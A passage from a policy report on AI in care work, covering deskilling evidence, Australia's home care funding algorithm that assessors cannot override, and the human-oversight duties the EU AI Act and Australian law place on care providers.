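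| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | While the doctor is looking | The same doctors earlier | Yes, after removal | No clear change |
| Korom and colleagues, Kenya | After the worker has written a decision | Colleagues without the tool | No | Fewer alerts on first attempts |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | After the worker has written a decision | Colleagues without the tool | No | Not measured |

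Software that marks a growth on the screen does part of the searching, so the doctor practises searching less. AI Consult leaves the first attempt to the clinical officer and then flags what she may have missed. She still gets the practice, along with feedback she would rarely have had working alone. People generally learn from attempts followed by correction, so it is plausible that commenting afterwards is better for skill.

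But the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. The Polish doctors had decades of experience and little left to learn, while the clinical officers had coaching and more room to improve. Searching a video is also a different task from working out a diagnosis. The Norwegian beginners, too, used software that marked growths while they looked, and their unaided detection rate did not fall.

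Evidence from outside healthcare fits the idea. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. This is probably the clearest demonstration of never-skilling so far, although the trial covered one short task and did not measure what people learn over months. The same article describes accountants who had forgotten how to do several routine tasks when they lost an automated system they had used for more than a decade.

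Dealing with an AI tool's comments afterwards can take time. In the first Kenyan study, clinical officers with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 for those without it, mostly because they were dealing with its comments. In the later trial, visits took 11 minutes in both groups, perhaps because staff ignored more of the advice. A care worker with many people to wash before breakfast has less time to spare than the staff in either study.

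### What anyone knows about care workers

Most tools in care homes act before the worker does. A bedroom sensor reports movement before she has gone to look, and a drafting tool writes the note before she has put the visit into words. With PainChek, the software reads the face but the worker answers the 33 questions herself. If the order matters, as the Kenyan results suggest, answering the questions could teach a beginner what pain looks like, while the face scan could keep her from learning to read faces.

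There is no good evidence on whether any of this happens. Most of the 33 empirical studies that Sucharitrak lists deal with whether staff accept a technology, how usable it is or how much time it takes. Going by that list, none tested what care workers could do unaided after working with a tool.

The nearest study is Naseer and Dellve's (2025) Swedish survey of assistant nurses, who do much the same work as nursing assistants elsewhere. It covered upskilling and the use of welfare technology, the Swedish term for devices such as sensors and digital alarms. Its best-known figure, that about half had received training in the technology, reflects what employers offered, not what workers could do. The survey also questioned people only once, so it can't show whether anyone's skill rose or fell. Workers who are already confident may seek out both training and new devices.

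Scientific American reports an American survey from June 2026 in which 70 per cent of nurses and 77 per cent of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey covered licensed professionals and measured their worry, not whether they had lost skills. People can also worry too little, like the British social workers who saw errors in colleagues' AI notes but none in their own.

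Four skills seem most exposed. The table gives reasoning from how the tools work, not findings.

| Skill | Example | How a tool might weaken it | How a tool might build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing change | A woman needs more help to stand than she did last week | Workers make fewer visits and wait for an alert | The worker hears what the nurse found after she raised a concern |
| Reading distress | A man stiffens when someone lifts his arm | The app reads the face | A checklist names signs that a beginner would overlook |
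| Judging an alarm | The bathroom sensor went off, but the cleaner is in there | A filter hides doubtful alerts, so nobody practises sorting them | A log shows which alerts were real |
| Describing what happened | "She coughed twice while drinking" | Software chooses what to mention | A question after the visit makes the worker think back |

Noticing change in a resident is probably the most serious skill to lose. A nurse can learn to use a new pain scale in an afternoon, but a worker learns what is normal for a particular resident over weeks of washing and feeding him, and no course can replace that. This knowledge is also what the software most often lacks.

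New nursing assistants have no experience to rely on, unlike the Polish doctors, who had 28 years of it. Never-skilling, or not learning a skill in the first place, is therefore likely to be the bigger problem for this workforce. It is also the problem researchers have studied least.

### Remedies that somebody has tested

Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now", but the studies contain some hints about what might work.

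The most popular suggestion for preserving skill is regular practice without the tool. The Polish centres in effect tried this, since doctors did 648 of the 1,382 examinations after installation with the software off. If the drop in detection was real, alternating days with and without the software did not prevent it. A longer break may be more useful, because the Norwegian doctors were at their old level once they stopped using the software entirely, though they may never have fallen below it.

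Teaching people about AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect them from its mistakes. In the trial that Sánchez describes, wrong advice misled doctors who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. All of the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped a little. The trial also measured errors made while using the tool, not lasting skill.

The best result so far comes from Penda's clinics, which combined feedback with coaching. A care home could copy the coaching cheaply. For example, a senior care worker might go through a few of last week's alerts and pain scores with each new colleague and explain which were right and how she could tell.

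Training can also target the skill directly. Sucharitrak lists a Canadian study of virtual reality training in communicating with people who have dementia. The study followed the training over time but was qualitative, so it doesn't measure how much better people became at reading distress, and it did not examine the effects of AI tools. Budzyń and colleagues suggest other approaches, including software that explains its output and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think a case through before they accept an answer. Both still need testing as protection against deskilling.

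Sánchez proposes that organisations audit how well staff perform without AI, and calls for research on whether such audits work as a safety measure. A simple audit in a care home could have a nurse and a care worker separately assess the same resident's pain each month with the app switched off, then compare notes. A randomised trial would not be much harder. Researchers could assign new care workers to learn pain assessment with or without the app for six months, then ask all of them to rate residents' pain from the same videos without the app.

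## Australia's home care assessment algorithm, which assessors cannot override

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set the level of home care funding for older people in Australia, using findings that assessors enter into a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An assessor who thinks the level is wrong cannot change it, whereas a clinical officer in the Kenyan clinics could keep her own decision if she disagreed with a red alert.

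Assessors are not care workers, and many need clinical qualifications. But the level they pass on determines how many hours a care worker can spend with the person, so care workers are often the first to notice when it is too low.

### From an interview to a funding level

The tool determines who can join Support at Home, which replaced the Home Care Packages programme, and at what level. It also covers the Commonwealth Home Support Programme, which provides more basic help. The assessor's interview with the older person can take up to three hours if their needs are complex. Officials told a Senate hearing that about 24 per cent of assessments take place by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

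During the interview, the assessor uses one or more of 11 clinically validated scales, according to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. These include scales for mobility, memory, incontinence and depression, and a cognitive test designed for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. The assessor's answers then go into an algorithm with three layers:

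1. what the person can and can't do
2. how well the person's needs are already being met, for example by a husband who cooks
3. "compounding factors" that make someone's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and support

The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but not the third, which is a set of regression equations fitted to past assessments. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue for a Support at Home place.

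The assessor can also type notes into free-text fields, but these do not affect the funding level or priority. The notes help the assessor write a support plan once the level is known. A second person, the assessment delegate, then signs off the decision.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* and the department both describe this algorithm as rules-based. It does not learn from new cases, and many people would not call it AI. The oversight problem is the same either way, because a person has to put their name to a result that software produced.

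### What one level is worth

Support at Home has eight ongoing funding levels. Their approximate yearly budgets when the programme began were:

| Level | Yearly budget | Increase from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,700 | |
| 2 | $16,000 | $5,300 |
| 3 | $22,000 | $5,900 |
| 4 | $29,700 | $7,700 |
| 5 | $39,700 | $10,000 |
| 6 | $48,100 | $8,400 |
| 7 | $58,100 | $10,000 |
| 8 | $78,100 | $20,000 |

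Suppose a woman with dementia lives alone and needs help washing and eating breakfast every day. A tenth of her budget goes to managing her care. If an hour's visit costs $100, the rest pays for almost seven visits a week at level 5 and about five at level 4. At level 4, she would therefore be alone on two mornings a week unless her family filled the gap or she paid for more visits herself.

The priority category can matter as much as the level. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint to the Ombudsman from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, who faced a 10 to 11 month wait despite her considerable needs. Her assessment could be badly out of date by the time her funding arrived.

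The median time from applying to receiving ongoing Support at Home services was 347 days, according to department figures cited in the Inspector-General of Aged Care's submission *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026). The algorithm determines who waits longest, though it doesn't cause the shortage of places.

### How the override disappeared

Assessors could override the tool in its early tests. Development began in 2020, and in 2022 assessors tried it out on actors playing older people, in a trial overseen by Flinders University. A three-month national trial of 22,002 assessments followed in 2023, mainly to collect data for the classification system.

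The department asked the consultancy Taylor Fry to check whether those data were good enough. Taylor Fry limited its opinion to a system that would work alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25, and said it would be prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it determine funding. Its brief did not cover whether the algorithm could perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker, and it urged the department not to rely on its opinion alone.

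Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Assessors used the depression and incontinence scales with fewer than 3 per cent of people, or under 660 for each scale, probably because most people did not meet the criteria for them. Very few assessors used the cognitive scales in the first half of the trial, before the department reminded them to. Equations fitted to these data might therefore have underestimated how much help people with dementia need. Assessments from 2024–25 later informed changes to the algorithm, which may have corrected this.

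Officials told the Senate hearing that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The tool came into use on 1 July 2024, according to *New tool to improve aged care assessments*, a press release by Wells, then the aged care minister. The ban on overriding took effect 16 months later, with the new Aged Care Act.

The released papers show that department officials prepared talking points for phone calls to tell the organisations that employ assessors on the eve of the change. Assessors could still depart from the algorithm to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, but had to accept its result for ongoing home support. A new edition of the assessment manual, due on 31 October 2025, told them not to use the override function to change someone's level, for example from level 3 to level 4.

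The department based its position that assessors cannot override the algorithm on section 81-10 of the Rules, which sets criteria for each level and does not allow assessors to assign a different one. It prepared an answer for officials who were asked how anyone would know the algorithm was right if assessors could no longer exercise clinical judgement. They were to reply that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors still used their judgement when filling in the tool, and that the department would monitor the results. Assessors would not be able to override the level for First Nations people either, but should consider using culturally appropriate scales.

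The override button remained, but an assessor who used it had to give a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any breach of the guidance with the assessor's employer.

### The case for a fixed result

The department has a serious argument for the ban. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate hearing that under the old programme, people with similar clinical needs received very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of packages at the highest level, but as many as 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Differences in age and health could explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it.

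Because money is limited, giving one person more can mean a longer wait for another. Allowing overrides could also bring back the old variation between assessors if some used them far more than others. Families who know how to argue might do better than others.

Pugh also pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds under the old programme as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. This evidence is weaker because people may leave money unspent when they can't find a provider or are saving it for a crisis. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, blamed providers' limited capacity when critics raised a later $1.4 billion underspend, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

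Rae told a radio station in March 2026 that the tool was "doing a good job" and that waits for an assessment had fallen from up to 10 months to under one month, according to HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026). Rae was comparing the longest waits under the old system with typical waits under the new one. The median wait was 25 days in early 2026, compared with 27 days in 2024–25 and 14 days in 2020–21, according to the Inspector-General's figures.

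The algorithm gives two people with identical answers the same level, but its results can still be inconsistent because two assessors may answer differently about the same person. One may see a man struggle out of his chair, while another, assessing him by phone, hears him say that he manages fine.

### Why critics think the levels are wrong

The Inspector-General makes the most specific criticism, arguing that the algorithm gives too much weight to physical ability early in the calculation. Somebody with dementia may be able to wash and dress but be unsafe doing it alone. If the algorithm counts that person as independent, it may steer them towards a low level of support before it accounts for their memory and judgement. In the same submission, the Inspector-General also criticises the tool for assigning a level without first working out which services a person needs and what they cost.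 According to the Inspector-General, some people received so little support that they felt they had to enter residential care.

These reports come from people who contacted the Inspector-General's office, so they can't show how common the problem is, and neither can the number of formal complaints. Officials told the hearing that the department had registered about 800 requests to review assessment decisions since November 2025. It had completed 181 of them and changed the decision in 24, or 13 per cent.

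The government has cited the low rate of formal reviews as evidence that the system works. HelloCare (2026) reported that others in the sector think older people may seek few reviews because the process is unfamiliar and difficult. The decisions changed on review are also hard to interpret. A reviewer who must apply the same rules can correct a wrong answer on the form but probably can't raise a level merely because it seems too low, so a decision that is upheld may still be a poor one.

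Another criticism, made in Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, is that errors in the 11 scales compound. If each scale were right 95 per cent of the time, all 11 would be right for only 57 per cent of people (0.95 to the power of 11). This figure overstates the problem, because assessors use only the scales a person needs and a small error may not change the level. The article's more important point is that no study has tested how well the assessments predict the services people later need.

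MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an investigation of complaints could miss faults in the algorithm itself. The Australian Human Rights Commission called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* compared the algorithm with Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts, and with the computer-guided planning that Australia's disability insurance scheme is adopting.

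### The Ombudsman's findings

On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report finding that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He also found that public information did not properly explain how an assessor's answers lead to a result, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

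The department had also failed to follow two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt. One was that agencies should explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms behind them, and let people have the decisions reviewed. The other was to put a body in charge of monitoring and auditing such decisions.

Anderson said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official wrote in one of the released emails that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was not a black box. The two views are compatible because regression equations are easy to inspect, but only for people who have them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether experts could use this information to reproduce people's results.

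Some of Anderson's findings undermine the department's claim to consistency. The department had not checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. It defended the tool by citing the 2023 trial and the more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

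Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes Anderson as saying that the department did not "understand key components of the legal framework it created". The charge is serious because the department justified the ban on overriding as a legal requirement.

Anderson made ten recommendations. The main one was to change the law so that a delegate could substitute a different decision when the algorithm's result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, without committing to act on it.

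Anderson's investigation did not test whether the algorithm's levels were clinically right or establish how often people got a wrong one. He wants an independent clinical evaluation. His report is strong evidence that the department governed the tool badly, but it can't show whether the levels are worse than the ones assessors used to choose.

### Four ways to change a result

In early June 2026 the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the tool. Egan (2026), in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, reported that the review would not cover human oversight, and that staff could now correct errors in an assessment. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, proposed a bill to return the decision to assessors. Later that month HelloCare (2026) described a rule change as a real improvement for people in absurd situations, but noted that assessors still could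 not override the result.

On 2 July the Senate passed Ruston's bill despite Labor's opposition (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). Minister Rae promised a different mechanism the same day. He said an assessment organisation could refer a case to the head of the department if it believed the tool had not captured a person's needs (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*). The government now expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

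| Route | Who starts it | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error | Assessment delegate, within 42 days | The department | In force |
| Review | The older person or a registered supporter, within 28 days | The department | In force |
| Escalation | Assessment organisation | Head of the department | Expected January 2027 |
| Override | Assessor or delegate | Assessor or delegate | Passed by the Senate, not yet law |

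Ageing Australia, which represents providers, welcomed the escalation route and said it would bring back a human element. The Inspector-General thought it fell well short of an override, and Anderson doubted it would be enough.

If assessors disagreed with 5 per cent of 200,000 results a year, they would have 10,000 cases to refer, or about 40 every working day. By the time of the Senate hearing, the department had finished fewer than a quarter of the 800 review requests it had received. To keep up with the referrals, it would need many more reviewers or a very narrow definition of "exceptional". Under a narrow definition, people with ordinary but wrong results would have no new remedy.

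In November 2026 a Senate committee published an interim report that made 19 recommendations and urged the government to change the law immediately so that a person could intervene at the point of assessment. HeadTopics reports that senators from different parties criticised the reliance on automated tools. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June, and over 6,400 had died in the queue, according to data from earlier in the year. Many of those who died were probably already very ill, so it is unclear from this figure how many deaths the wait hastened.

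The law still bars assessors from overriding the funding level. Ruston's bill would also have to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. The government has commissioned an independent review of how the system sets levels and priorities, and plans to publish it in the first half of 2027.

### What the assessor still adds

At the Senate hearing, independent senator David Pocock asked what the point of a delegate was if they couldn't override the tool. Department official Julia Atkinson answered that the delegate provides a "check and balance" by confirming that the assessor has used the tool as trained. She said the human decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately represent the person.

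The algorithm's result can only be as good as the answers entered, and a skilled assessor gets better answers. She might notice that the fridge is empty although a client says he cooks, or ask his daughter to leave the room before raising incontinence. She also writes the support plan and explains which services the funding can buy.

The delegate does much less than a human "in the loop" normally does, because they review the output but can decide only whether the inputs were right. This review guards against a wrong entry, but not against an algorithm that produces the wrong level from correct entries. A family told that a qualified person signed off the decision could easily assume that this person agreed with it.

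The ban on overrides may also lead assessors to alter their answers to get the level they think is right. For example, an assessor who is convinced that a woman with dementia needs level 5, but knows from experience that she will get level 4, could record that she needs help to shower when she only needs reminding. There is no published evidence of how often this happens. If it does happen, the variation between assessors that the department wanted to remove will continue without the department being able to see it, and the data it uses to refine the algorithm will become less accurate. Allowing overrides with a written reason would at least leave a record.

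Some assessors will do the reverse and stop asking about details the tool can't use, because busy people have less reason to ask about something that can't affect the level. The department has also blamed assessors for some wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's article *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*.

### What an override rate would reveal

If the law allowed assessors to override the algorithm, the share of results they changed would alone be weak evidence of whether the algorithm or the assessors were right, even though it would be the first figure people asked for.

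Let *e* be the share of the algorithm's results that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong results that assessors would put right, and *w* the share of right results that they would wrongly change. Overriding reduces the number of errors only if:

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

The table applies this to 200,000 assessments a year and assumes assessors correct 60 per cent of the wrong results. All the rates are invented, because nobody has measured them.

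| Algorithm's error rate | Right results wrongly changed | Override rate | Errors without overrides | Errors with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 4.0% | 10,000 | 5,900 |
| 5% | 5% | 7.8% | 10,000 | 13,500 |
| 10% | 2% | 7.8% | 20,000 | 11,600 |

The last two rows have the same override rate, but overrides add 3,500 errors in one and remove 8,400 in the other. When the algorithm is usually right, even a small tendency to change correct results can add more errors than the overrides fix. This is the strongest form of the department's argument, but it depends on figures the department has not published.

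Counting errors also gives them equal weight, but a support level that is too low can put a person in hospital or a nursing home, while one that is too high wastes money that could have helped somebody else. A government could reasonably accept giving some people too much support to avoid giving others too little, and could limit the cost by requiring a second opinion before assessors move anyone more than one level.

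The details of the overrides would be more informative than the rate. If assessors mostly raised the levels of people with dementia, that would support the Inspector-General's criticism and show the department which part of the algorithm to fix. If a few assessors made most of the changes, the problem would more likely be training. A very low rate could mean that the algorithm was good, or that assessors trusted it too much or feared trouble from their employer.

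The department may already have some of these data. Assessors used the tool for 16 months before the ban, and the October 2025 papers describe the permitted reasons for an override as "now limited", so the department may have a record of how often assessors disagreed with the tool before then. It also planned to track use of the override button from November 2025. But officials at the Senate hearing could not say how many times delegates had challenged a result.

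The department could collect better evidence without changing anybody's funding. Before seeing the algorithm's level, assessors could record the one they would have chosen, and experts who had seen neither could assess a sample of the same people in their homes. Comparing the three would give estimates of *e*, *d* and *w*. This could start with the independent review due in 2027.

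## What the law asks of a care provider that uses AI

Australia's dispute over overrides concerns an algorithm the government runs. Care homes choose most of their other AI tools themselves, and different laws apply to those. Suppose a private home in the European Union with 60 residents buys a fall detector, a pain assessment app like PainChek, a tool that writes care records, and a rostering tool that assigns staff to shifts and residents.

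The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight. Even so, it would probably require a trained overseer with real authority for only two of the four tools, and not before December 2027.

### Developer and deployer

The AI Act calls the company that makes a tool the "provider", which is confusing in a sector where providers run care homes. The legal definition, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. This report uses "developer" instead. The care home is a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A care worker who uses the tool on a shift is neither, so these duties fall on the worker's employer.

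Under Article 25 of the Act, a home can become a developer without writing any software. This happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, evaluating staff is a high-risk use, so a home that has its fall detector's software rate how quickly each worker answers alerts could take on the developer's duties for that system. This is probably less of a concern if the manager reads the log and evaluates the workers personally.

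The developer's transparency rules may also apply to a care group that renames its AI record-writing tool. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that these rules cover organisations that put their own brand on a chatbot or content tool.

### Two routes to "high-risk"

The strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act.

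The product route covers AI that is itself a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess that product before sale. Medical devices are among these products, and the pain app almost certainly qualifies. PainChek was in the lowest-risk class of device in 2021, but the EU's Medical Device Regulation now puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment at least one class higher, and devices in that class need an outside assessor.

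The fall detector is harder to classify because its developer may sell it as a medical device or as an alarm, and the classification depends largely on the purpose the developer states. An alarm that protects people is high-risk only if the law also requires an outside assessment of it. An assessment of its radio signal would not count, because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, excludes products that need an outside assessor only because of risks such as radio interference (Council of the European Union, 2026). Two detectors with the same sensor and software could therefore fall under different rules because their makers describe them differently.

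The other route depends on what the tool is for. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the listed uses include recruitment, employee monitoring, performance evaluation and task allocation. Annex III covers task allocation based on a person's behaviour or personal traits. A rostering tool that fills shifts by availability and qualifications is therefore probably not on the list, but one that assigns the heaviest residents to the fastest workers is. Developers can claim an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal name of the Omnibus, still requires developers to document their reasons for claiming the exemption, and national authorities can ask to see them.

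| Tool | Regulated product? | Listed use? | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall detector | Only if sold as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Only if it also evaluates staff | Depends on the stated purpose |
| Pain app | Yes, a medical device | No | Yes |
| Record writer | Only if its output is meant to guide diagnosis or treatment | No | No, in its basic form |
| Rostering tool | No | Yes, if it uses workers' behaviour or traits | Often |

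The Act does not treat ordinary note-taking as a high-risk use, so the AI record writer is subject to the lightest rules even though its errors are among the hardest to notice.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The developer can build safeguards into the product or tell the deployer which ones to put in place. The article lists five things an overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. This table gives examples of these for the pain app.

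| What the overseer must be able to do | With the pain app |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults | Know that the scan can fail on a face stiffened by Parkinson's disease |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Keep looking for pain after a result of "no pain" |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know that a resident with six signs of pain still gets "no pain" |
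| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Arrange pain relief despite a low score |
| Intervene in its operation or stop it | Abandon the scan and use a paper scale |

A trained care worker could do most of this, but arranging pain relief normally takes a nurse or doctor, so the home would have to involve a nurse in overseeing the app or give care workers a reliable way to get a nurse's decision. Just naming the care worker on duty as the overseer would not be enough.

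Article 14 could become narrower for medical devices. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit several of the developer's obligations, including those in Article 14, where product law already gives at least equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. Medical device rules do cover whether people can use a product safely, but it is less clear that they protect against automation bias as directly as Article 14 does. The Commission cannot use this power to limit care homes' duties under Article 26.

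### What the home itself must do

Article 26 requires the home to use a high-risk system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). It doesn't specify a number of training hours or a test, and it doesn't define "support", but a nurse who is responsible for 60 residents and has no time to look at the scores arguably lacks it.

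The home also has to monitor how the system works. If the home has reason to think the system endangers people, it must stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities. It must report serious incidents and keep any system-generated logs it controls for at least six months. Six months of logs would give a manager the data to spot repeated errors.

An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this duty does not give them a right to refuse the system. National law can go further. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say over technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The home must also tell people when it uses a listed system to help make decisions about them. A care worker would therefore have a right to know that software helped decide which residents she cares for.

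Article 27 places a further duty on homes run by public bodies or by private organisations that provide public services. Before they first use a listed system, they must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system, but it does not have to include evidence that the oversight works.

The training duty that covers all four tools is much weaker. Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Mondaq reports that the Commission wanted to remove this duty from organisations. The Omnibus kept it in a weaker form: organisations must take measures that support AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level in any individual. The recitals, the explanatory part of the law, give the burden on smaller companies as the reason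 for the change.

A home must still consider its staff's education and experience, and the people on whom it uses the tools. A single slide show for everyone, in a language that some night staff struggle to read, would be hard to defend. But a home that gave all its workers a suitable short course could comply even if many of them still believed every fall alert or disbelieved them all.

The maximum fine for breaching the deployer's duties depends on the size of the organisation. It is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and for small and medium-sized businesses the lower figure applies. If the imaginary home had a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine would be €120,000.

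### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them because the national authorities and the technical standards that tell developers how to comply were behind schedule. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
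| Ban on emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025, weakened from 27 July 2026 |
| Telling people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk listed uses, such as evaluating staff | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as the pain app | 2 August 2028 |
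| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The marking rule may affect the record writer. It exempts tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user put in, so simple dictation is probably exempt, but software that summarises a whole visit probably isn't. The mark has to be machine-readable, so a nurse reading the note might not see it unless the record system displays it.

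Residents will have less protection than the dates suggest, because there is an exception for older systems. A high-risk system that was on the market before the rules apply falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Legal 500 says that, according to the recitals, this test applies to each type and model. If the home's pain app went on sale in 2026 and its design stays much the same, the developer and the home may never have to meet the high-risk rules for it. The same could be true for a home that buys the app in 2029.

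The exception is reasonable in that a home should not have to throw out a working tool because a law has changed. But it also gives developers a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid major redesigns after it, including ones that would make errors easier to spot. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, so residents of a municipal home could end up with more legal protection than those in a private home that uses the same app.

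### Monitoring the people who give care

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, and the lower figure is again the limit for smaller businesses. The home could not, for example, buy software that analyses care workers' voices to show the manager who sounds resentful.

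The pain app does not fall under this ban. The recitals to the original Act exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue from the meaning of emotion, and the app scans residents, not workers. A tool that read residents' moods from their faces would probably also fall outside the workplace ban, which exists mainly because employers have power over employees, but the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. The home would already have to tell residents about the tool, as Data Protection Report notes.

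The ban also has gaps that matter to care workers. The legal definition of emotion recognition depends on biometric data, such as a face or a voice. In the Austrian record-writing trial, software analysed transcripts of what a worker said and extracted signs that she was overworked and exhausted. The ban probably wouldn't apply there, because exhaustion is a physical state, not an emotion, and a transcript isn't biometric data. Data protection law would still apply, because it gives special protection to information about a worker's health and the AI Act leaves it in place.

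Software that judges how staff work is usually permitted, but it will count as high-risk. One example is hospital software that checks whether staff clean their hands. *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance in healthcare settings* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of such systems, which use cameras, wearable sensors or radar. Hospitals have a good reason to want them, because the World Health Organization found that health workers cleaned their hands on only about 39 per cent of the occasions when they should have.

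Accuracy reached 95 per cent for camera models built for a particular intensive care unit but fell to 56 per cent for models meant to work anywhere. If these figures mean the share of occasions judged correctly, a worker with 40 occasions in a shift would get about two wrong judgements from a unit-specific model and about 18 from a general one. A manager who used the general model in a disciplinary meeting would then be relying on judgements that are wrong nearly half the time. Most of the studies were small technical tests, and Lin and colleagues found a significant lack of formal checks on fairness.

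Telling workers about systems like these in advance is useful but does not protect them from a wrong assessment. The requirement for a competent overseer with authority matters more, because someone must be able to reject the software's assessment before it reaches the worker's file. In a small care home, the overseer may be the manager who bought the system to identify poor performers.

The Omnibus also now lets developers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions and only if other data will not do. The developer of a pain app could use such data to test whether its camera reads darker faces as accurately as lighter ones. A care home may run such checks too, but this rule does not require it to.

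### The same home in Australia

If the home were in Adelaide, no law like the AI Act would apply to it. Its main duties would come from the Aged Care Act 2024, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and includes a statement of rights for older people. SEMPHN's *New regulatory guidance for allied health professionals in aged care* describes how the new system registers providers, strengthens the Quality Standards and protects whistleblowers. The whistleblower protections could help a worker who reports that managers are ignoring a faulty tool.

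The seven strengthened Quality Standards set general expectations on matters such as risk management, records, staff competence and clinical care. None is about AI, but they apply whether or not software is involved. If nurses leave a resident in pain because an app reported "no pain", the provider cannot excuse the poor care by blaming the app. The Standards cover all four tools, including the record writer, which the AI Act mostly does not regulate. But they do not list what an overseer must be able to do, and an auditor may not think to ask about it.

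Incident reporting has the same strength and weakness. Under the Serious Incident Response Scheme, providers must report eight kinds of incident, including neglect, unexpected death and unreasonable use of force, within 24 hours for the most serious and 30 days for the rest. A missed fall alert is not one of the eight. If a resident lay on the floor all night because a detector failed, the home might have to report neglect or an unexpected death, but the regulator would learn about the detector only if the home mentioned it. Near misses, such as a fall that the detector missed but a worker happened to hear, would normally stay in the home's own records. If a faulty model caused accidents in 50 homes, the regulator could therefore mistake them for unrelated incidents.

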